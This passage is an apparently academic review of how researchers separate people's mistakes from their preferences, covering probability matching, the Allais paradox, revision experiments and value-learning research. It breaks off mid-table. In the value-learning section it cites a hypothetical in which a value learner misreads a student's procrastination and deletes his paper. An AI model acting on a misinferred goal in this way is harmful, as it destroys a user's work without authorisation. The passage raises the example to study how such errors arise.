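*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) argues that researchers can make almost any behavior look optimal by adjusting what they assume about people's beliefs and goals. One of its examples is a study of soccer penalty kicks, which found that goalkeepers save more shots when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet nearly all jump early. Kickers score most often by aiming high, but usually aim low. The study concluded that the players were behaving optimally, because they also care how they feel after failing. A goalkeeper may feel worse about letting in a goal if he stood still, and a kicker may prefer having his shot saved to missing the net.

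This account of what players want may well be true. But as Bowers and Davis point out, if goalkeepers had waited and kickers had aimed high, researchers would have called that optimal too, by taking the players' goal to be saving or scoring. The behavior therefore doesn't support the claim that players reason well. It could support a claim about their feelings if researchers also had independent evidence, such as goalkeepers jumping early less often when nobody was watching.

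Simple experiments on perception have the same problem. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, note that researchers usually assume participants want to maximize correct answers. But someone asked whether a faint signal is present may prefer missing a real one to reporting one that isn't there, because a false report feels like lying. Participants may also want to save time or energy, or to avoid boredom. A response that looks like a mistake if the goal is accuracy could be a good choice for someone with one of these other goals.

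Rahnev and Denison add that any way of turning evidence into decisions is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. This is too strong as stated, because the theorem they cite covers only methods that no other method beats in every possible state of the world. The forager's strategy D makes more errors of both kinds than B, so no belief about how common poisonous mushrooms are would make D the better choice, provided that she likes meals, dislikes poison and finds the two strategies equally easy. If the researcher keeps the goal fixed, assuming different prior beliefs can make different strategies optimal, but not every strategy.

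Even a good fit to a group can hide individual mistakes. Rahnev and Denison reanalyzed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. Groups in such tasks often look nearly unbiased on average, but in 57 of the 68 sessions, the participant favored one answer more than chance would explain. This matters for pragmatic evaluation because it judges individuals.

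Defenders of these models reply that critics have mistaken the models' purpose. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, say that each model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and that the aim is rarely to show that people are optimal. They argue that optimal behavior isn't defined until someone specifies the problem. In their view, experiments can refute a particular model but not the general approach. They add that other kinds of psychological model have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian models at least make those parts easy to see.

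This is a good defense of the research, but it doesn't show whether people reason well by their own goals, which matters most for judging them. If "optimal" always means optimal for an assumed problem, someone can be optimal under a researcher's model and still reason badly by her own goals.

Researchers can reduce the flexibility by measuring some of the inputs independently. Griffiths and colleagues cite an experiment in which students predicted, for example, how long a man would live, given his current age. The experimenters took the distribution of lifespans from real data instead of choosing one that fitted the students' answers, and the answers were often close to the best predictions. But the experimenters still had to assume a goal for the students. They compared the answers with the median, the age that a man is equally likely to die before or after. This is the best guess for someone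 who wants to minimize the average size of her errors. A student who wanted the best chance of being exactly right should have guessed the most common age of death.

*Credo for optimality*, a commentary by Stocker, argues that assuming people are optimal is worthwhile because it leads to discoveries. People see tilted lines as tilted slightly away from the angles they should expect, whereas standard models predict a bias toward those angles. Stocker and a colleague added the assumption that the brain has limited capacity for representing angles and uses it efficiently. The new model fitted the bias and led them to discover a relationship between how biased people are and how finely they can tell stimuli apart. A revision that correctly predicts something new deserves more confidence than one that only fixes an old failure. For the goalkeepers, the equivalent would be an account of their feelings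 that also correctly predicted what they do in another situation.

### Paying people to have a goal

Economists often avoid guessing what participants want by paying them to pursue a goal the experimenter has chosen. Vernon Smith called this inducing value. In a simple market experiment, the experimenter promises a buyer $5 for each token she buys from other participants. If she buys one for $3, she keeps the $2 difference. Each token is therefore worth $5 to her, even if she has no other use for it.

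In papers published in 1976 and 1982, Smith set out the conditions for this to work:

- **Nonsatiation:** she always prefers more of the reward to less.
- **Salience:** her reward depends on what she does, and she understands how.
- **Dominance:** the reward matters more to her than anything else about the experiment, such as effort or boredom.
- **Privacy:** she knows only her own rewards, so envy and generosity don't affect her choices.

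Studies of probability matching show what paying participants can achieve. Suppose a light randomly turns green 75% of the time and red 25% of the time, and a person has to guess each color in advance. Someone who always guesses green will be right 75% of the time. Many people instead guess green about 75% of the time and red about 25%, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

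If each correct guess earns a prize, always guessing green is better for almost anyone who wants prizes, including people who dislike risk. Comparing two guesses of green with one of each color shows why.

| Guesses | Chance of at least one prize | Chance of two prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 93.75% | 56.25% |
| Green, red | 81.25% | 18.75% |

An experimenter doesn't have to know how much a participant values the second prize compared with the first, or how much she fears getting nothing. If the participant prefers more prizes to fewer and has no other goal, guessing red is a mistake. Payment makes this assumption about her goals much safer.

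Rubinstein (2002) asked students to guess the colors of five cards, drawn from a colored deck and put in separate envelopes, and to imagine winning a prize for each correct guess. Guessing green, the most likely color, for all five would win the most prizes on average, but only 42% of a class of 50 and 38% of a class of 74 did so. A popular alternative was to guess two greens and one each of blue, yellow and brown, roughly in proportion to the colors' chances. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since there were only five guesses to make. But because the prizes were imaginary, a student might have cared more about giving an answer that looked like a typical draw.

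In 1959, Sidney Siegel and a colleague compared paid and unpaid participants in a guessing task. Participants guessed which of two lights would come on and saw the result after each guess. One light came on 75% of the time. Unpaid participants chose that light close to 75% of the time. Those who earned five cents for each correct guess chose it more often, and those who also lost five cents for each wrong guess chose it almost every time.

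The unpaid participants may have been making a mistake, and money may have made them think harder. Siegel suggested that people also enjoy varying their guesses, because repeating the same answer is dull. Over 100 guesses, matching costs about 63 cents if correct guesses earn five cents, and $1.25 if wrong guesses also lose five cents. Someone who matches in the first case but not the second may value variety at between 63 cents and $1.25, or she may not have bothered to work out the best strategy until more money was at stake. Her choices are the same either way, which illustrates the general result that behavior alone can't determine both a person's goals and how rational she is.

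In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy ran three experiments that gave participants large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. Many participants came to choose the better option every time, and all three changes helped. This is strong evidence that people can stop matching, but weaker evidence about why they match at first. Money may change what people are trying to do or how hard they try, while feedback and training may correct their beliefs about the lights or teach them a better strategy.

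Psychologists can also infer people's goals by studying how they arrive at their guesses. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* suggests that people quickly form an expectation, such as three greens in the next four trials, and then use it as their answer to the harder question of how many times to guess green. In three experiments reported in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, matching became less common after changes designed to make people less likely to form such expectations or to think them relevant. These changes should have made little difference if people matched only because they liked variety, so the results favor the view that many were making a mistake.

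Another suggestion is that matchers are looking for patterns. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, a reply to their critics, Bowers and Davis (2012) mention a study that described matching as nearly optimal on this assumption. They object that the study didn't consider a simpler learning process that could produce the same behavior without being optimal. Looking for patterns is sensible for someone who has to discover from experience whether the lights are random, but it can't explain Rubinstein's results, because his students had no earlier colors to learn from.

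### Does the grade carry over?

Raising the payment can make rival explanations less plausible. If a person keeps matching for 100 guesses when each correct guess earns $100, she gives up about $1,250 on average, so she would have to dislike repetition very much for matching to be worth it. No payment rules this out completely, and an experimenter can't use her matching to prove that she cares more about the money. Smith's dominance condition is therefore an assumption about her goals as well as a feature of the experiment. The assumption is reasonable when the payment is large and the task is short.

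If the conditions hold, the experimenter can judge how well a participant earns money in the experiment. He still doesn't know what she values for its own sake, since two participants who earn the same $20 may want it for different purposes. This doesn't affect his judgment, since both would rather have $20 than $10, but it means the experiment can't supply the values Stich's formula needs for judging their reasoning elsewhere.

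Smith's 1982 paper added a condition for applying laboratory results outside the laboratory: people must behave in the same way wherever similar conditions hold. This condition is of limited help because ordinary life often differs from the laboratory in ways that matter. Someone guessing lights gets an answer within seconds and can try again hundreds of times, whereas someone choosing a career may wait years to find out how it went and never see how the alternative would have gone. Training that stops people from matching when they guess lights isn't available for choosing a career. A habit of looking for patterns costs money when an experimenter has made the lights random, but it can be useful to a fisherman whose catch depends on the tides.

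An experiment may still reveal a bias that helps psychologists interpret what people do elsewhere. If a psychologist finds that a woman tends to treat the most typical-looking sequence as the best set of guesses, he has reason to suspect the same mistake when she spreads her bets at a racetrack. But he must assume that she pursues her own goals in much the same way as those he paid her to pursue. The card experiments are a reason to be cautious about that assumption, because 25% of people turned the 7 in Wason's puzzle and 86% checked the 19-year-old in Kirby's bar, even though the two cards have the same logical role.

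## Can people's own reports and corrections separate mistakes from preferences?

The psychologists and economists who ran these experiments all supplied the goal by which they judged people. They could instead let people judge themselves. In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after someone explained what was wrong with it, and rational if she understands the criticism and stands by her choice.

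An observer could tell the forager that, over 1,000 mushrooms, strategy B would bring her 255 more meals than strategy C but also 10 poisonings, and ask which strategy she wants. He wouldn't need to know w, the harm of one poisoning measured in meals, because she would weigh the facts by her own values. If she switched to B, he would conclude that C had been a mistake.

### Savage changes his mind

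The best-known correction of this kind began at a 1952 conference in Paris, where the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices between gambles. In the version Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice:** Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
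| **Second choice:** Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because its prize is five times as large and almost as likely. Savage had the same preferences at first. He then noticed that in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same amount whichever gamble a person picks, so they give no reason to prefer either one. For the other 11 tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage concluded that anyone who prefers Gamble 1 should also prefer Gamble 3. He changed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". His rule that people should ignore whatever two options have in common is called the sure-thing principle.

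No values for the prizes can make Gambles 1 and 4 both come out ahead in expected value. If we leave out tickets 12 to 100, preferring Gamble 1 requires

0.11 × V($500,000) > 0.10 × V($2,500,000) + 0.01 × V(nothing)

and preferring Gamble 4 requires the opposite. Stich's formula for comparing cognitive systems also multiplies values by probabilities and adds them up, so an evaluator who uses it has already taken Savage's side. Allais thought that a reasonable person could prefer Gambles 1 and 4. She might say that winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than simply winning nothing, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home.

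Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would follow Savage once they had heard his reasoning. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who broke the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, while those who followed it read an argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common response, but the sample was small and the prizes were imaginary.

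Economists later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle and 87 followed it. After reading the argument for the opposite choice, 32 of the 60 switched to following it and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The number of people breaking the principle went from 60 to 61.

If a mistake is whatever people correct after an explanation, then 32 people had been wrong to break the principle and 33 had been wrong to follow it. All 65 may have been mistaken by their own standards. But each person read only one argument, and some might have kept their original choice, or returned to it, after reading the other.

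Some participants had broken the principle in the opposite direction from the one Allais defended, and there is no well-known argument for doing that. After the explanations, the switching in this case went mostly one way. Sixteen of these participants switched to following the principle, and only two people moved from following it to breaking it in this direction. The opposite-direction violations therefore look much more like ordinary slips.

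### Choosing the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid lecturing people by asking them in advance which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw rules drawn with colored circles, where each circle stood for an unspecified gamble. They could have a rule applied to their choices or choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. In the second stage, they made 33 choices between gambles, including many that earlier researchers had used to show people breaking the rules. In the third, they saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had asked for. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of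 these decisions could determine their pay.

| Rule | What it requires | People who asked for it | Conflicts where they changed their choices to fit | Conflicts where they gave up the rule | Conflicts they left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | An option picked from three is also picked from two of the three | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | Pick a gamble that gives a better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
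| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | If A beats B, a chance of A beats the same chance of B | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Changing a part that two gambles share doesn't change which is better | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice when it comes up again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

In the remaining conflicts, people changed something else, usually without removing the conflict. Across all 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time and gave up the rule 13% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in the 47% as mistakes, because people had asked for the rule, seen that they had broken it and then chosen to follow it.

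People who had asked for a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't asked, a difference small enough to be chance. So people's stated principles may be sincere and still be a poor guide to what they do.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule to test whether people would agree to any rule an experimenter offered. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Only 11% of people asked for these reversed rules. When their choices conflicted with a reversed rule, they changed the choices to fit the rule 20% of the time and gave up the rule 35% of the time. At least when the results for all six rules are combined, they show that people were not simply obeying the experimenters.

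### Which violations do people regret?

The combined figure hides large differences between rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data one rule at a time, comparing each rule with its opposite. For only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, they found reliable evidence that people regard violations as mistakes. They then published a plan for a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives and ran it online with 451 people. They found the same effects as Nielsen and Rehbeck, but smaller.

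Their reanalysis doesn't show that people are happy to break the other four rules. The consistency rule had one of the highest rates of revision, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite to compare. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may not recognize a violation of a complicated rule even when someone points it out. Three of the four rules involve gambles built from other gambles, which are hard to think about. A participant who leaves such a conflict unresolved may be standing by her choice, or may not understand what is wrong with it.

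Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too attractive. Next to absurd alternatives, almost any sensible rule appeals to people. They dropped the reversed rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let participants revise all their decisions, including those that didn't conflict with anything. They also displayed the gambles so that people could see a possible reason to break a rule, as in this choice:

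| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but X offers a 42% chance of €9 and Y only 38%. The dominance rule therefore requires people to pick X. But a person who picks X and lands in the last column will get nothing and know that Y would have paid her €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret could reasonably pick Y.

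In two choices like this, 52% of participants broke the dominance rule at least once. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which don't show what the other gamble would have paid, and none of them broke the rule. The first group's choices are consistent with two explanations: the fuller display may have let them act on their dislike of regret, or it may have made the better gamble harder to recognize.

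Herweg and colleagues used people's revisions to distinguish mistakes from intentional violations. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. Intentional violations and mistakes were about equally common for dominance, but intentional violations were clearly more common for the other three rules they tested.

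Much of the apparent disagreement with the earlier study comes from how the researchers counted people who changed nothing. In roughly 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues counted as intentional, the participant had never asked for the rule and hadn't changed her mind about it. Some of these participants may have understood the rule and rejected it. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person may also decline a rule because she expects to follow it without help. If she then breaks it and is too tired to reconsider, Herweg and colleagues would record an intentional violation.

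Nielsen and Rehbeck made the opposite choice and studied only conflicts involving people who had asked for the rule, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule (from 73% to 43% for transitivity). Neither count is neutral, so we can't determine from these experiments what share of violations are mistakes.

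### What does a revision show?

Even a clear revision may not correct a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their study online with 500 people, focusing on the independence rule and its opposite. Under independence, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee. Under the opposite rule, they should prefer the chance of coffee, which makes no sense if they simply want the drink they like better.

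| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People who had asked for the absurd, reversed rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had asked for the sensible one. This is better explained by many participants being confused, or wanting to tidy up the screen, than by every revision revealing a mistake. If every revision did, people were often wrong not to follow a rule that nobody has reason to follow. Participants who did worse on comprehension questions about the experiment were also more likely to ask for the reversed rule.

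The reversed rules provide an estimate of how often people revise their choices merely because they are shown a conflict. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the irrelevant-alternatives rule in 78% of conflicts, but did so for its opposite in only 14%. Confusion or a wish to seem consistent can hardly explain a difference that large. For independence, the figures were 34% and 24%, but only 29 conflicts involved the reversed rule, so the difference could easily be chance.

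In the online study, people who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule less often than people who scored below average (27% versus 36% of the time) and gave up the rule more often (30% versus 17%). The more reflective people may have found reasons to reject the rule, or they may have thought harder about their original choices and trusted them more. In either case, the changes made to fit the rule don't seem to come from better insight.

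Failing to revise is equally ambiguous. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a version of their experiment in which participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of using a rule. More of them asked for rules, so they had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33% of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 65% at their last. The increase is more likely due to fatigue than to a new preference for inconsistency.

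A revision may also create a preference instead of revealing one. One participant said that the choices she switched were the ones that had troubled her most. She may never have had a settled preference between those gambles and may have used the rule to form one. Her final choices can be sensible without showing that her first ones were wrong.

The forager's explanation for changing her mind matters for the same reason. Suppose she gives up strategy C and explains that she had thought half of the doubtful-looking mushrooms were poisonous, when in fact 3.8% are. An observer can check that belief against the mushrooms, so he has good evidence that she made a mistake. But suppose she had the numbers right and now says, "I suppose I shouldn't worry so much about getting ill." She may have realized that she had been giving illness more weight than it really has for her, or talking to the observer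 may have made her care about it less. In the second case, C suited the preferences she had before they talked.

He could check whether she keeps to the change for months, applies it to foods he hadn't mentioned, and sticks to it after hearing the best case for caution. These signs would make it more likely that the change is a correction, but they wouldn't prove it, because an advertisement can also change a person's tastes for years, and a stubborn person can resist a good argument.

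### Discarding suspect choices

Economists who advise governments face the same problem. They traditionally assume that people are better off with what they choose, but they can't draw clear advice from this assumption when choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of food in a cafeteria display. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to keep relying on choices without assuming they are always consistent. On their definition, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available.

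Suppose a woman takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, but never takes stale bread if she can have either. Cake and fruit are then both better for her than bread, but neither is better than the other. An economist can advise the cafeteria to get rid of the bread, but has no basis for recommending cake over fruit or fruit over cake.

To say more, the economist has to discard some of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when evidence from outside the choices, such as psychology or neuroscience, shows that a person didn't properly notice, remember or understand her options. If a camera shows that the woman can't see the cake when the fruit is at the front, the economist can ignore what she chose on those days. She always took cake when she could see both, so cake is better for her.

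In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel gave the example of American visitors to Britain, who are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody thinks they enjoy looking left or want to be hit. Looking left is a mistake under almost any goals, like the forager's strategy D, and it is easy to identify as one because we are so confident about what pedestrians want.

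The method has two weaknesses when the goals are less obvious. One is that any mistake a person makes every time counts as the right choice. If the forager always uses C when she could use B, then C is better for her by definition. An economist who discards none of her choices is in the same position as the observer who assumed she picks the strategy that serves her better.

The other is that outside evidence doesn't by itself determine whether to discard a choice. Suppose a brain scan shows that the forager feels strong fear whenever she looks at a doubtful mushroom. One economist discards her choices because fear distorts her judgment, while another keeps them because the fear shows how much she minds being poisoned. They agree about the scan but disagree about whether fear belongs to her goals or to her planner, the part of her that turns goals into behavior.

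### Finding mistakes with bets

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that choices can sometimes reveal mistakes on their own, provided that we look at bets. Suppose a coin that a woman knows to be fair has landed heads five times in a row. She can have $10 if the next toss is heads or $8 if it is tails, and she chooses the $8. If she is trying to do well, she must think that

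P(tails) × (V($8) − V($0)) > P(heads) × (V($10) − V($0))

She values $10 more than $8, so this can be true only if she thinks tails is more likely than heads. We don't need to know how much she values money or how she feels about risk. We have found that she mistakenly believes a fair coin is "due" to land tails.

The inference assumes that money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. That is almost certainly true of a coin toss but often false of other events. A homeowner who buys fire insurance makes a bet that pays only if her house burns down. She may know exactly how unlikely a fire is and still want the bet, because she would need the money much more after one. Her choices depend on the probability of a fire multiplied by the value of money after a fire, and an observer can't separate the two without an assumption about one of them. Likewise, an observer in the cafeteria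 could infer only the product of a woman's reliability and the strength of her preference from her choices.

The observer can use bets to estimate what the forager believes. Suppose he picks a doubtful-looking mushroom and offers her a choice between $10 if a laboratory test shows it is poisonous and a lottery with a known chance of winning $10. He varies that chance and finds that she is indifferent when it is 20%. If $10 is worth the same to her in either case, she thinks the mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, although the true figure is 3.8%.

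He now knows that she has a false belief, and he found it without knowing w. He has also improved his estimate of w. At a 20% chance of poison, it makes sense to reject the mushroom whenever w is above 4, so her caution no longer suggests that w is above 25.5. But he still doesn't know whether C is the better strategy for her. To find out, he could tell her the true figure and see whether she continues to use C. If she does, he has to assume that she believed him and now reasons well about what he told her.

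Kőszegi and Rabin's method therefore works better for mistaken beliefs than for mistaken decisions, because an economist can check a belief against the facts. There is no similar check when a person knows exactly what her options will bring and still seems to choose the worse one.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Both methods try to remove the effects of mistakes from people's choices to find out what they really prefer. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, although psychologists have found no such agent.

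They illustrate this with a man who, like the woman in the cafeteria, takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who shares the man's feelings but has perfect attention, knowledge and self-control. The SuperReasoner might still feel more like cake when it is in front of him. He hasn't miscalculated anything, so an economist who removed every error would still not find a single preference between cake and fruit.

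The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for a person's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. They can ask what she would prefer if she were not making a particular mistake, and treat the answer as better evidence of what is good for her than her actual choice. For example, if she orders a dish because she misread the menu, we can work out what she wanted without any theory of an inner agent.

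Hausman's reply covers the menu and the forager's false belief, where someone can identify the mistake without first saying what the person prefers. It doesn't cover the cake case, where the only sign of a mistake is that her preferences vary with the display. An economist who calls this variation an error has assumed that a rational person's preferences would stay the same, and the SuperReasoner example gives a reason to doubt that. The variation is also a problem for pragmatic evaluation, because Stich's formula requires a single number for how much she values cake, and there may be no such number if her values really change with the display.

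Savage's change of mind seems to be a successful purification, since he found the error himself. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) examined the structure of his reasoning and defended it against an objection based on the philosopher John Broome's work. But they concluded that his reasoning doesn't support behavioral economists' claims to identify people's underlying preferences. Savage accepted the sure-thing principle and used it to change his own choice. An economist who corrects someone else's choice in the same way needs a reason to think that person accepts the principle too, and many people still violate it after it has been explained to them.

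### How reliable are people's judgments of themselves?

Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether a value learner could avoid the problem by accepting people's own assessments of how rational they are. They argued against this because the assessments vary so much. In a 1984 study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. People within one culture disagree about the rational response to Allais's problem, and some contradicted their earlier view in response to Slovic and Tversky's arguments. The order of questions in a survey can change what people say about their values. People also tend to overlook their own biases.

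A person's own assessment of her mistakes would partly reflect her upbringing, what she had recently heard and how the interviewer phrased the question. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply ask her. Their evidence shows that no single answer deserves complete trust, but not that answers are worthless. Courts still learn from eyewitnesses, whose accounts also vary with upbringing and phrasing. An interviewer can ask the same question in several ways and see which parts of the answer stay the same. People from many backgrounds would presumably also agree that they don't want to be hit by a car.

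Numbers are harder to get than this sort of agreement. To compare B with C, the observer needs to know whether w is above 25.5, so he might ask the forager how many meals she would give up to avoid one poisoning. If irrelevant digits from a social security number can change what people will pay for chocolate, then a number mentioned earlier in the conversation may change her answer. Suppose she says 15 when he has just mentioned the number 10, and 40 when he has just mentioned 90. Whether C counts as a mistake or as good reasoning then depends on which number he mentioned. Experiments on revising choices don't supply w either, because they may show that a person regrets a choice, but not how much she lost by making it.

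Her report can still help if he has other evidence that is likely to have different errors. He might find out how much she pays for a kit that detects poison, or how much work she missed the last time she was ill. If her answer, her spending and her medical history all suggested a w of about 100, he would have good reason to believe it, for the same reason that an examiner without an answer key can trust informants who agree. This works only if the sources don't share a bias. An exaggerated fear of poison would increase both the number she gives and the price she pays for the kit, so their agreement would prove very little.

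A person's reports sometimes conflict with their choices. Suppose the forager always says, however he asks, that a poisoning is about as bad as missing five meals. He tells her the true figures for both strategies, she repeats them correctly, and she goes on using C. If her report is right and she wants nothing else from the mushrooms, using C leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 205 meals for every 1,000 mushrooms. If her choice is right, she has badly misjudged how much she minds being ill. He has learned that she is probably wrong about something, which he couldn't have learned from her choices alone. To decide whether the mistake is in her report or her strategy, he has to know whether she is better at reporting her preferences or at choosing a strategy, and both abilities are part of the mind he is trying to assess.

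## What can a value learner recover, and on what assumptions?

When the forager reports one preference and acts on another, the observer has to decide which to trust. A value learner has this problem from the start, so it needs assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of these, because people often agree in their judgments of one another, and neither behavior nor a preference for simple explanations could produce that much agreement.

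Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong give examples of such assumptions in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes, which helps settle conflicts among one person's preferences. Most of these assumptions seem too obvious to state, and programmers may unknowingly build them into software when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be too complex to write by hand.

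An assumption that people share can still be false, just as the villagers who learned one rule from the same grandmother could all be too cautious. People also have evidence that the argument leaves out, because each of them knows something about her own goals by introspection and can suppose that others are like her. That supposition is itself a normative assumption, but it takes the place of many smaller ones. A machine can't start from its own case in this way, so its designers have to supply the assumptions.

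### Naming the bias in advance

One approach is to tell the value learner which mistakes to look for. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) covers false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In the paper's model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the bias.

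Evans and colleagues describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Suppose k is 1, the café is eight steps from the start, the nearer branch is five steps from the start, and the branch she enters is two steps before the café. At the start, the café counts for a ninth of its value and the nearer donut for a sixth, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 1.5 donuts to her. When she reaches the branch she enters, the donut there counts in full and the café for a third, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than three donuts. The café is therefore worth between 1.5 and 3 donuts to her.

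The observer can now also grade Alice's reasoning. By eating the donut, she lost between one third and two thirds of the value she could have had. But this grade values her goals without discounting, which favors the preferences she had when she set out for the café. An observer who favored her preferences at the donut store would say that she had sensibly abandoned a bad plan. Her walk is consistent with both views, so the choice between them is a normative assumption.

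Evans and colleagues' program didn't need to be given k. It considered many combinations of values, beliefs, bias and random error, and calculated how well each explained what a person did. In one test, a simulated person went to the donut store twice and once took a long route to the café that avoided the tempting branch. The program gave a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model that allowed only random errors inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% (±7 percentage points) said she preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that people make these inferences the way the program does.

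People's explanations also depended on what they already knew about her goals. In another experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, and those who then saw Alice's lapse rated temptation highest as the explanation. A separate group didn't see the earlier walks or know whether she was familiar with the town. They more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the second one better. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs a better standard than human judgment. A program that matches people's judgments shares their assumptions about Alice, which may be wrong.

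### What a wrong assumption does

A bias can make goals easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan illustrate this with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behavior doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

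Suppose the better reward is worth 4 to her, falling into the hole is worth −100, and the chance of falling is 10%. Going for the reward is a mistake, because its expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100, or −6.4. If she thinks the chance is only 1%, she expects 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 100, or 2.96, so she goes for it. An observer who knows about her optimism learns which reward she prefers and can see that she is making a mistake.

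An observer who thinks she judges the risk correctly will conclude that the reward is worth more than 11 to her, since otherwise it wouldn't justify a 10% chance of losing 100. He overestimates its value almost threefold and approves of her choice. If he watches her make the same choice many times, he will only become more confident in this estimate.

Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. Most people would say he underestimated the work. A value learner that instead explained his behavior by hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

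### Learning the bias from examples

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues asked whether a value learner could work out a person's planner from data. This is impossible without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

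Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving around random grids, each with seven squares that gave a reward or a penalty. One simulated person planned perfectly. Five had a bias, such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping. Another six were copies of these that also made random errors. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it.

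| What the value learner assumed | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with random errors | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
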